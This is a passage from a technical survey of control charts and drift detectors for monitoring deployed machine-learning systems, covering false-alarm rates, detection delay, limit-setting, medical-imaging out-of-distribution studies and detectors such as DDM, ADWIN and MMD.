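The hospital would get a false alarm about every 71 days, five times as often as expected. Requiring four unfamiliar images before an alarm would lengthen the interval to about 600 days. Since counts are whole numbers, no threshold gives an interval of 370 days.

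Large changes are detected quickly. If the share of unfamiliar images rises to 4 percent, the chance of seeing three or more in a day is 77 percent, and the average wait for an alarm at that threshold is 1.3 days. With a threshold of four, the chance is 57 percent and the wait is 1.8 days. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the share only doubles, to 1 percent, a threshold of three gives an 8 percent chance of an alarm each day and an average wait of about 13 days.

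These figures assume that the hospital can tell exactly which images are unfamiliar. A detector that matched the FDA-led study's results on children's X-rays would flag 85 percent of unfamiliar images but also 15 percent of ordinary ones. With that detector, the expected number of flags would rise only from 15.3 to 17.7 a day, while the three-sigma rule would require 27. The chance of an alarm would drop from 77 percent a day to between 1 and 2 percent, and the average wait would be more than two months. The shift is about 0.7σ, so going by the table of run lengths, a CUSUM chart of the same counts would need between 10 and 38 days.

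### The FDA-led imaging study

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues tried both uses of control charts on medical images. The paper is the journal version of the study of children's X-rays, and adds to and revises the preprint's results. The researchers kept the three-sigma rule for single images and compared several ways of computing image features. Where they reported more than one distance measure, the table shows the results for cosine similarity.

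| Unfamiliar images | Features | Unfamiliar images flagged | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices from the wrong angle | Autoencoder | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CT slices from the wrong angle | Supervised | 98.0% | 15.2% |
| Images other than chest X-rays | Autoencoder | 91.2% | 5.6% |
| Images other than chest X-rays | Supervised | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Children's chest X-rays | Supervised | 85.4% | 14.9% |
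| Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | Supervised | 85.2% | 17.4% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns, without labels, to compress images and reconstruct them. In the CT test, the ordinary images were horizontal slices through the abdomen and the unfamiliar ones were vertical slices. The autoencoder's features were about equally far from the average for both kinds, so its sensitivity (the share of unfamiliar images it flagged) was only 0.014. The supervised network reached 0.980, but the researchers had trained it with labels showing which slices came from the wrong angle. A hospital would have such labels only if it knew in advance what might go wrong. The X-ray tests are more realistic in this respect, because the supervised network learned only to separate healthy from abnormal adult X-rays.

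The last two rows of the table show that the method flagged X-rays from another hospital about as often as children's X-rays. The children's images also came from a different collection, so the method may have responded partly to differences in equipment or image processing, not only to age. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that an alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause.

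They also compared their method with Deep One-Class Classification, which trains a network to enclose ordinary images in the smallest possible sphere. The control-chart method flagged more of the unfamiliar images in all three comparisons, but on CT slices it also wrongly flagged more of the ordinary images.

The tests on CT slices and on other image types followed the same design as the one on children's X-rays, with 100 images a day for 60 simulated days. In the first 30 days, 0–1 percent of images were unfamiliar. From day 31, the share rose to 3–5 percent for CT slices and 2–4 percent for images other than chest X-rays. The CUSUM chart detected the CT change two days after it began and the other change on the day it began. A three-sigma chart of daily averages flagged the CT stream on day 34, but most later points stayed just inside the limit, and it largely failed to flag the other stream.

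In an appendix to the preprint, Zamzmi and colleagues raised the CUSUM chart's k from 0.10 to 0.75, and the detection delay grew from two days to four for CT slices and from one day to two for other image types. They recorded no false alarms at any setting, but 30 days of unchanged inputs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even the binomial chart above, which averages one false alarm every 71 days, would have a 65 percent chance of producing none in 30 days.

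The three-sigma chart's poor results may come from the way the researchers set its limits. They write that they judged "an individual test image or a day's batch of test images" by the same range, computed from the mean and standard deviation of in-distribution images. Taken literally, this means the limits for daily averages were about ten times too wide. The results leave it unclear whether the limits were set this way, because several daily averages came close to the lower limit. With limits that wide and 4 percent of images unfamiliar, the unfamiliar images would have to lie about 75 standard deviations from the mean to bring the average to the limit. That is very far, but possible if the network places ordinary images very close together.

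The CUSUM results also suggest that the Shewhart limits were too wide. With k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, which the paper gives as common settings, a sum that starts near zero can pass the threshold in one day only if that day's average is more than 4.5σ from the mean. But on the Shewhart chart, this stream's averages mostly stayed within 3σ. Unless the researchers used a much lower threshold, the two charts must have used different values of σ, and a Shewhart chart with the smaller value would also have raised an alarm on the first day. The standard run lengths are therefore better evidence for CUSUM's advantage than this experiment.

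On the stream with children's X-rays, the CUSUM chart detected the change within a day. Its earlier false alarms may have arisen because the ordinary adult images differed slightly from the training images that defined the reference mean, as the 15 percent of wrongly flagged adults also suggests. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that the alarms arose partly because older children's X-rays resemble adults', but this is less likely, since the resemblance would better explain missed children. If new adult images differ from the reference mean by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the average of 100 of them is off by one σ, and a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 will raise an alarm about every ten days. Errors in estimating the mean and σ have the same effect.

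The paper also says that its charts adjust their limits as data change, but the method it describes computes fixed limits from the training images.

Zamzmi and colleagues planned to test the method on real hospital data with actual dates. Their software is now public as *DataMonitor*, from DIDSR, the FDA division that works on medical imaging and software. Other work has focused on choosing the settings of CUSUM charts. Prathapan and colleagues charted a mammography program's daily specificity, the share of cancer-free exams it correctly cleared, before and after they applied a noise filter to the images. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart detected the change in about four days, with roughly 990 days between false alarms. For normally distributed data, the expected figure is 465 days. The simulated figure was probably higher because each run had only 60 unchanged days and began with both sums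 at zero, which left little time for a false alarm to build up. The filter had raised specificity from 83.7 to 87.6 percent, so the alarm marked an improvement on that measure.

A later tool, *AIM-CU* (2025), presented at a medical imaging conference, lets users specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and computes the CUSUM settings that achieve it. According to its developers, it also estimates the detection delay for a given change in performance, so a hospital can see how much reducing false alarms would slow detection before it starts monitoring.

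### Charts on a neural network's embeddings

Zamzmi and colleagues compared every image with a single average. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) uses a separate reference sample for each class the network can recognize, and does not assume that embeddings follow a normal distribution. When the network labels a new image a cat, for example, the chart compares the image's embedding with those of cat images from the training data.

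The comparison uses data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a cloud of points. The version they recommend builds on projection depth. For an embedding m, it considers every direction p through the cloud, measures how far m lies from the median in that direction, and keeps the worst result:

O(m) = max over p of |p·m − median| / MAD

D(m) = 1 / (1 + O(m))

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. The recommended version also allows for clouds that extend further on one side. The chart then plots a rank r, the share of the reference sample that is no more central than the new point, and raises an alarm if r is 0.05 or less. Like the Shewhart chart, it uses each point by itself. If new embeddings vary exactly as the reference sample does, 5 percent of them should raise a false alarm, whatever the shape of the cloud.

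The main test used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as animals and vehicles, with 90 percent accuracy. Each embedding has 16 numbers. Malinovskaya and colleagues ran the chart on 10,000 ordinary test images and on 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, which are outside the ten classes. Depending on the type of depth and the size of the reference samples, the chart flagged 73 to 93 percent of the novel images. But it also flagged 30 to 54 percent of the ordinary ones, instead of the intended 5 percent.

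Some of these flags were useful, because the chart flagged, on average, about 92 percent of the 958 test images that the network had misclassified. A dog that the network takes for a cat will usually look odd among cats. But even with the largest reference samples, the chart also flagged about a quarter or more of the correctly classified images. The researchers had built the reference samples from the training images that the network classified most confidently, which varied less than the test images. Enlarging each sample from 2,000 to 4,000 images added less typical examples. With the recommended measure, flags on ordinary images then fell from 49 to 31 percent, but detection of novel images also fell, from 92 to 79 percent.

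Using a reference sample of held-out images, grouped by the network's predicted label and including those it misclassified, would by construction bring the false-alarm rate close to 5 percent. It would probably also reduce the number of novel images detected, because some of their embeddings fell within the range of ordinary ones.

Measuring depth added little in this test. With the largest reference samples, a simpler chart based on the network's final confidence scores caught 79 percent of novel images, the same share as the recommended depth measure. It flagged 33 percent of ordinary images, compared with 31 percent for the depth measure. Malinovskaya and colleagues did not settle when to update the reference sample or how to keep unfamiliar data out of it. Prokeš and colleagues' speech monitor, which uses separate references for genuine and fake recordings, has a similar design and had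 the same problem with references built from training data.

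## False alarms, detection delay and how limits are set

Wider control limits make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of real changes. With a good chart, the extra delay is short for large changes and much longer for small ones. Many charts raise false alarms far more often than their designers intended, because the data do not meet the assumptions used to set the limits.

### The smallest possible delay

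Let f₀ be the distribution of the plotted number while the process is in control, and f₁ its distribution after a change. The log-likelihood ratio, ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], is positive if an observation x is more likely after the change than before it. The average of this ratio after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence of the change each observation carries:

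D = E₁[ ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) ]

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden developed the first theory of worst-case detection delay, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, recounts. To first order, the smallest average delay that any chart with a given ARL0 can achieve is

delay ≈ ln(ARL0) / D

Each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and a chart needs about ln(ARL0) units to signal a change without raising false alarms too often. Halme and Koivunen (2026) report in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that a CUSUM chart of log-likelihood ratios has the smallest worst-case delay of any chart with the same ARL0. For normal data whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of a standardized value y is δ(y − δ/2), so a CUSUM chart of these ratios is equivalent to the one in the previous section with k = δ/2.

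For such a shift, D = δ²/2. A one-sigma shift therefore has a D of 0.5, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6, observations to the detection delay. The CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL0 of 465 and detects this shift in 10.4 points on average. Raising h to about 7.3 makes ARL0 ten times as long but increases the delay only to about 15 points. The increase is small because a CUSUM chart's ARL0 grows exponentially with its threshold while its delay grows linearly, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. The delay grows much more on a Shewhart chart, where making false alarms ten times rarer requires limits at 3.64σ and lengthens the delay from 44 points to about 240.

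The formula predicts the extra delay from a longer ARL0 more accurately than it predicts the total delay. For an ARL0 of 465, it gives a delay of 12.3 points, longer than the CUSUM chart's actual delay, because it omits terms that are negligible only when ARL0 is very large.

Small shifts are expensive because D depends on the square of the shift. Halving the shift makes each observation a quarter as informative.

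| Shift in the mean | D | Extra observations to make false alarms ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.5σ | 0.125 | 18 |
| 0.25σ | 0.031 | 74 |

Halme and Koivunen simulated a half-sigma shift and found that the worst-case delay of a CUSUM chart rose linearly with ln(ARL0), with the predicted slope of 1/D. Averaging more images each day shortens the delay because it makes the same shift larger relative to σ.

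Real detectors can be much slower than this limit, because their designers seldom know f₀ and f₁. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the formula to programs that detect when a language model starts making things up. Using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word), Itkin estimated a D of 3.5 and a smallest possible delay of 1.3 tokens at an ARL0 of 100. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations they caught, but every detector caught fewer than a third. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens by a measure that also accounts for the missed ones.

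Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. But the limit of 1.3 tokens may be too low, because the estimate of D treats the measurements as independent and normally distributed, which Itkin calls the wrong model for these data.

ARL0 is also only an average. A daily chart with an ARL0 of 370 has a 50 percent chance of a false alarm within 256 days and an 86 percent chance within two years. Designers can instead limit the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that the smallest possible detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the period's length to the permitted probability. In Itkin's data, a typical text has about 120 tokens, so a 1 percent chance of a false alarm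 per text requires a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token, which would double the smallest possible delay compared with a rate of 1 in 100.

### Skewed and correlated data

Three-sigma limits give the usual average of one false alarm per 370 points if the points are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation. Monitors of AI systems often plot distances or counts, which are skewed. In the previous section's example, a skewed count of unfamiliar images gave a false alarm every 71 days. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input with two normally distributed features has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so its three-sigma limit is 8. The distance exceeds 8 for 1.8 percent of ordinary inputs, which means a false alarm every 55 inputs on average.

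Setting limits at percentiles of the plotted number's own distribution solves this problem. For the squared distance, the 99.73rd percentile is 11.8, which restores an ARL0 of 370. This requires a larger reference sample, since only two or three of every 1,000 reference values lie above that percentile. Transforming the data to look normally distributed is riskier. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that it can hide informative outliers, and they cite a study in which a widely recommended transformation made decreases in the mean exceptionally hard to detect.

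Autocorrelation means that each point resembles the ones before it, as when the same patients return for several days. High values arrive in runs, which cause false alarms on EWMA and CUSUM charts. Suppose the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and fades geometrically over longer gaps. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 then varies about 1.5 times as much as it would if the points were independent. If its limits were calculated for independent points, the share of points outside them rises from 0.3 to 5.4 percent.

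*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) describes several remedies for correlation between successive observations. One is to keep only one observation in ten, which weakens the correlation but makes the chart react ten times more slowly. Another is to forecast each value from earlier ones and chart the residuals, which are the differences between the forecasts and the actual values.

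Residual charts detect lasting shifts more slowly than the same charts would on independent data, because correlated observations partly repeat one another and each provides less new information. In the example above, a one-sigma rise moves the later residuals by only 0.58 of their standard deviation, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 14 days to the detection delay instead of 4.6. If the forecast is an EWMA, it catches up with the new mean and the residuals return to an average of zero, which leaves the chart little time to detect the change.

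Weekly cycles cause a similar problem. Suppose a hospital mostly X-rays emergency patients at weekends, and this raises the daily average by 1.5σ. With limits computed from weekdays, each weekend day has a 6.7 percent chance of a false alarm, which means about one false alarm every seven or eight weeks. Computing the limits from all days together puts the upper limit about 4σ above the weekday average, which makes the chart slow to detect weekday changes.

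Factories that make several products on one line face the same difficulty. Chang and Ghafariasl describe subtracting each product's target value from its measurements and dividing by that product's standard deviation, so that all products can share one chart. A hospital could do the same for each day of the week, but a year of reference data contains only 52 Saturdays, so the estimates for each day would be less precise. Plotting weekly averages also removes the weekly cycle, but may delay an alarm until the end of the week.

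### Limits computed from too little data

*What are Control Charts?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, quotes Shewhart's rule of thumb that at least 25 samples of four observations are needed before concluding that a process is in control. Even those 100 observations leave much uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. The table shows how a nominal ARL0 of 370 changes when the estimate of σ is off by a typical amount, even with a perfect estimate of the mean.

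| Reference points | Typical error in σ | ARL0 if σ is too low | ARL0 if σ is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 97 | about 1,700 |
| 100 | 7% | 190 | 760 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 300 | 460 |

Zwetsloot and colleagues write that a chart with estimated parameters generally needs an impractically large reference sample to perform as well as one with known parameters. Waiting to collect that sample leaves the system unmonitored. Self-starting charts avoid the wait by re-estimating the mean and standard deviation after each point that raises no alarm. But they rely on assumptions about the data that may be impossible to verify and, like any baseline taken from live data, can treat an existing fault as normal.

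Q-charts work even when the mean or standard deviation is unknown. *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (Quesenberry, 1993) found that the usual three-sigma test has poor sensitivity on them, and that EWMA and CUSUM versions of the charts detect lasting shifts best.

In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) offer a way to get more accurate limits from a small sample. Their chart tracks a multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of a model's scores, which moves away from zero when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. An earlier method by Apley and two colleagues fitted the model on one part of the data and used the rest to set the limit. This gives the model less training data and leaves few points for estimating an extreme percentile.

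A bootstrap simulates collecting new data by drawing observations at random, with replacement, from the existing data. A plain bootstrap of the scores would show how future data vary but would treat the fitted model as exact. Different training data would have produced a slightly different model, whose scores on new data would have a slightly different average. Ignoring this variation makes the limit too low and causes extra false alarms.

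Wu and Apley therefore use two nested loops. The outer loop draws a new training sample and refits the model. Each sample contains about 63 percent of the original observations, some more than once. The inner loop draws simulated future data from the remaining 37 percent and computes the chart's statistic. After many repetitions, the limit for each time step is the percentile of the statistic that gives the desired false-alarm rate.

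Without a correction, the nested version makes the opposite error. The inner loop draws from only 0.368n of the n original observations, and the average of such a small group is itself uncertain. Once the chart has been running for a while, the variance of its EWMA is proportional to λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n, but the simulated variance is proportional to λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n. The procedure divides the simulated variance by the ratio of the two:

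k = [ λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n ] / [ λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n ]

With 2,000 observations and λ = 0.01, k is 1.25, so an uncorrected limit would be about 25 percent too high, but with λ = 0.2, k is only 1.01. The correction matters mainly for charts with a long memory. The paper's abstract describes the error as an underestimate of variability, but the derivation shows an overestimate. Wu and Apley also found that uncorrected limits were typically far too high.

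Wu and Apley aimed for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 at each point. With a simple linear model and 2,000 training observations, the corrected limits stayed close to that rate, while splitting the data gave rates above 0.06. With a small neural network that predicted the energy of a simulated pair of masses on springs, the corrected limits kept the rate at or below about 0.001. Splitting the data gave a rate nearly 100 times too high when the data had little noise. Splitting also detected the change sooner, but Wu and Apley note that this means little when false alarms are so frequent.

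Splitting works much better with a less strict target for the false-alarm rate, such as 0.01, or with more data. For a rate of 0.001, Wu and Apley estimate that splitting needs at least 10,000 observations just to set the limit.

The main drawback of the nested bootstrap is that it requires refitting the model 50 to 100 times. For the small network this took 3.2 minutes, or 0.7 minutes when split across ten parallel jobs, but refitting a very large model this many times would be impractical. The method also requires correct answers for the new data, assumes independent observations, and does not work directly with random forests and similar tree-based models. It controls the false-alarm probability at each point instead of ARL0, which would take too long to simulate. With λ = 0.01, neighbouring points are nearly identical, so false alarms come in clusters and the average time to the first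 one can be much longer than 1,000 points.

### Run rules and many charts

The four Western Electric rules, which date from the 1950s, raise an alarm for any of these patterns:

- one point beyond 3σ
- two of three consecutive points beyond 2σ on the same side
- four of five consecutive points beyond 1σ on the same side
- eight consecutive points on the same side of the mean

Adding the supplementary runs rules to a Shewhart chart with 3σ limits reduces ARL0, the average number of points between false alarms, from 371 to 91.75, according to NIST, which takes the figure from *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987). On a daily chart, false alarms would come about every three months on average instead of about every year. NIST notes that some users put less effort into responding to signals from the extra rules than to a point beyond 3σ.

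*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a healthcare text, finds that combining the three-sigma rule with two run rules balances false and missed signals well on charts of 20 to 30 points. A monitor that runs for years gives these rules many more chances to raise false alarms. A CUSUM or EWMA chart detects small shifts better over such a period, but it requires choosing in advance which size of shift to look for.

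Using many charts also multiplies false alarms. If a team monitors 50 independent features on separate three-sigma charts, the chance of at least one false alarm per sample is

1 − 0.9973⁵⁰ = 12.6 percent

so one comes about every eight samples. To restore an overall ARL0 of 370, each chart would need limits at about 4.04σ. A Shewhart chart with those limits would take about 845 points to detect a one-sigma shift in its feature, compared with 44 before. CUSUM charts can absorb the same correction much more cheaply, since making false alarms 50 times rarer adds only about eight points to the delay.

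The team could also combine the features into one multivariate chart. But Bzik warns in an article for the standards organisation ASTM that reducing many variables to a few can mask changes in individual ones. He suggests keeping the individual charts as well, with limits wider than 3σ. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that alarms from a multivariate chart are harder to interpret, and that teams with many charts need to decide which alarms to investigate first.

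### How many alarms are real

Even a chart with the intended false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose a system drifts once in two years, and one of its daily charts detects the drift. The expected number of false alarms in that time is 730 divided by ARL0, multiplied by the number of charts.

| Daily charts | ARL0 of each chart | False alarms in two years | Share of alarms that are real |
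|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 2 | 34% |
| 1, with Western Electric rules | 92 | 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 370 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 7,300 | 1 | 50% |

The setting in the last row delays detection less than might be expected. On CUSUM charts tuned to a one-sigma shift, raising ARL0 from 370 to 7,300 adds about six days.

When most alarms are false, people start to ignore them, a reaction called alarm fatigue. In the United States, between 94 and 98 percent of burglar alarm activations are false. Similarly, 95 percent of the alarms from ten daily charts with an ARL0 of 370 would be false.

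Ignored alarms lengthen the real delay, so a less sensitive chart can bring a faster response if staff investigate more of its alarms. Suppose staff investigate only one alarm in three, and the chart restarts after each alarm they ignore. With the CUSUM chart that has an ARL0 of 465, they would start investigating a one-sigma shift after about 31 points. If they investigated every alarm from a chart with ten times that ARL0, they would start after about 15 points.

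Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a written plan for what staff should do after an alarm. Some alarms may call for a full investigation and others only for closer attention. If investigations keep finding only ordinary variation, the team should check whether the limits still fit the process.

A designer who knows how often changes occur can control the share of alarms that are false. Halme and Koivunen describe a test that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. After each observation, the test uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a change has already happened, and it raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95 percent, the chance that an alarm is false is at most 5 percent. This guarantee requires knowing how the data are distributed before and after the change and how often changes occur, and a team monitoring a new AI system is unlikely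 to know all of these.

### Choosing limits from costs

Most research on control charts uses an ARL0 of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the costs of false and missed alarms. The delay formula turns this advice into a simple rule. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, C the cost of each day's delay in detecting a real change, and M the average number of days between real changes. For a daily chart, the cost per real change is approximately

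F · M / ARL0 + C · ln(ARL0) / D

The first term is the cost of the false alarms between two real changes, and the second is the cost of delay. Their sum is smallest when

ARL0 = F · M · D / C

Suppose a false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time, a day's delay costs $500, and a one-sigma drift occurs every two years. The best ARL0 is then 2,000 × 730 × 0.5 / 500, or 1,460 days. If a day's delay also costs $2,000, the best ARL0 is 365 days, close to the conventional 370. The conventional value therefore suits a system with one such drift every two years only if a day of undetected drift costs about as much as a false alarm. That may be a reasonable assumption for a program that sorts routine paperwork, but not for one used to read chest X-rays.

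Smaller shifts justify more frequent false alarms. For a half-sigma drift, with both costs at $2,000, the best average time between false alarms (ARL0) falls to about 91 days, because suppressing false alarms adds more delay when each day's data provides less evidence of the shift. With ten charts, if each real change appears on only one of them, the best ARL0 for each chart is ten times as long as for a single chart used alone.

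The costs are hard to estimate. Baudin (2024), writing about factories, notes that a false alarm sends a team on a "wild goose chase right now", while a missed alarm may cause defects only later. People who act early may also be accused of overreacting. Both pressures could lead an organisation to undervalue a fast response. The rule also treats F as fixed, although each false alarm may make staff less likely to respond to the next.

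The harm from delay may also grow over time, for instance when one failure sets off others. Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM chart for harm that grows exponentially. The chart adds a constant to its sum at every step, so it needs less evidence to raise an alarm.

A day's delay in detecting a change matters little if the change does no harm. Zwetsloot and colleagues criticise the common research assumption that a chart should detect every change as quickly as possible. If a process easily meets its requirements, they recommend widening the limits of a Shewhart or EWMA chart, or raising a CUSUM chart's k, so that the chart does not signal changes too small to matter.

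## Drift detectors built for machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own drift detectors for models that receive a continuous stream of data. Some are control charts under other names. Others compare a batch of new data with a batch of old data, and some of these can handle images and text as well as single measurements.

### Detectors that track errors

When correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, the simplest signal is whether each prediction was wrong. The detector receives a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct prediction, and looks for a rise in the share of 1s.

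The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over all t predictions so far. The standard deviation of that rate is

s = √[p(1 − p) / t]

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, and applies two limits:

Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min

Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

At the warning level, the system starts saving new data. At the drift level, it replaces the model with one trained on the saved data.

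The three-deviation limit makes DDM resemble a Shewhart chart of errors, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* groups it with statistical process control methods. But a Shewhart chart plots each period separately, while DDM plots an average over the whole history, which moves more slowly as the history grows. Suppose a model's error rate holds steady at 10 percent, then jumps to 20 percent. If the jump comes after 1,000 predictions, DDM reaches the drift level about 240 predictions later. After 10,000 predictions the delay is about 640, and after 100,000 it is about 1,900.

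The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), from 2006, measures the gaps between errors instead. Let m be the average number of predictions from one error to the next, and σ the standard deviation of these gaps. EDDM raises an alarm when

(m + 2σ) / (m_max + 2σ_max) < β

where the denominator is the highest value so far. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* recommends EDDM for changes that build up at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones, but warns that noise can easily trigger EDDM. The usual β is 0.9. At a 10 percent error rate, chance alone moves m + 2σ by about 12 percent even after 100 errors, so a fall of 10 percent is ordinary variation.

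The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum of how far each observation x exceeds the average μ plus an allowance K. It raises an alarm when the sum has climbed more than H above its lowest point:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − K

Alarm: Sᵢ − min(S₁, …, Sᵢ) > H

This is mathematically equivalent to Page's CUSUM chart, as Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*. But quality engineers take μ from a target or from Phase I data, and choose H to get the ARL0 they want. Drift researchers instead usually set μ to the average of all observations so far, including the newest, and seldom discuss how much the data vary.

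That omission has large effects because common software sets K to 0.005 and H to 50 whatever the data. These settings give an ARL0 of several hundred thousand predictions for a stream of 0s and 1s with a 10 percent error rate and a known average, but only about 3,000 for a measurement with a standard deviation of 1.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, has no fixed baseline. It keeps a window of n recent observations and tries splitting it into an older part of n₀ observations and a newer part of n₁. For values between 0 and 1, it signals a change when the averages of the two parts differ by more than

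ε = √[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

It then discards the oldest data until no split shows such a difference. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. Using this formula with δ = 0.002, after 10,000 predictions at a 10 percent error rate, the detector needs about 920 predictions at a 20 percent error rate before it signals a change. Versions that also use the data's variance detect the change sooner.

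Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that ADWIN's setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at a single check, not over the life of the stream. The limit is cautious in practice, since ADWIN raised a false alarm in only 0.9 percent of Farran's simulated streams of 2,500 stable observations. After each alarm, ADWIN compares new data with the period since the last change instead of with the evaluation data, which is a weakness when monitoring whether a system stays within the conditions it was evaluated on.

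Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, monitored a classifier's errors with an EWMA chart. They objected that most detectors of the time gave users no control over false alarms. If a detector gives a false alarm every 100 observations, five reported changes in 500 observations may all be false. Their chart compares an EWMA of recent errors with the average error rate since the start, and adjusts its limit as that average moves to keep the average time between false alarms (ARL0) constant.

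The limits come from formulas fitted to simulations, and at least one of them seems to be wrong. At a 10 percent error rate, the formulas give a limit of 3.4 standard deviations for an ARL0 of 400 but only 1.9 for an ARL0 of 1,000, which should have the wider limit because its false alarms are rarer. Anyone using the chart should recompute the limits by simulation.

### Comparing new data with old

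Two-sample tests check whether a batch of new inputs could have come from the same distribution as the reference sample, so they don't require the correct answers for those inputs.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

When nothing has changed, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D for samples of n and m values exceeds about 1.36 √(1/n + 1/m) in 5 percent of tests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the test to compare a classifier's most recent scores with a frozen reference sample. KSWIN, a popular detector, instead compares the newest values in a sliding window with older values from the same window, so slow drift can enter its reference sample.

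The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins. If pᵢ is the share of reference values in bin i and qᵢ the share of new values,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. For a normally distributed feature whose spread stays the same, PSI is roughly the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations, so a PSI of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations.

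Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, k, which is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are old inputs, and y and y′ are new ones. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, pairs from different samples are as similar as pairs from the same sample, and the result is near zero. To find a limit, analysts can divide reference data at random into two groups many times and record how large MMD² becomes by chance. With suitable kernels, MMD can in principle detect any change in the distribution, but a poorly chosen kernel may need a very large sample to do so.

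Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then test it on examples it was not trained on. If the inputs have not changed, it should do no better than chance. With 200 test examples, half old and half new, accuracy above about 56 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level. Nobody has to specify in advance which differences matter, but the classifier may learn irrelevant ones. Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?* that a feature that increases with time, such as a record number, separates any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

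A monitor can detect a shift faster if it learns what to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that keep retraining such a classifier with monitors that measure change in a fixed direction, all set to the same target ARL0. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 percent. The fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed, and it soon found the right one. A fixed monitor aimed at ambience in advance, using sample texts, was surprisingly slow.

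Learned monitors were also faster to detect a known model update in clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco. The update had changed the overall structure of the notes, and a classifier working on embeddings detected this sooner than a monitor using the language model's questions.

### Changes in predictions and model fit

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, applies a two-sample test to a model's predictions instead of its inputs. The test uses only a single predicted class for each input, even when the input is an image. It suits label shift, such as when an outbreak makes a disease more common.

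Suppose a model detects 80 percent of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. When 5 percent of patients have the disease, it flags 13.5 percent of all patients. If that figure rises to 24 percent, and label shift is the only change, the new prevalence must be

(0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20 percent

The team needs correct answers only for the old data, to measure the model's two error rates. But a new scanner that causes more false positives would also raise the share of flagged patients, and the same calculation would wrongly indicate an outbreak.

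Score-based monitoring looks for concept drift more directly. Here a score is the gradient of the log-likelihood for one observation:

s(θ; x, y) = ∇ ln P(y | x; θ)

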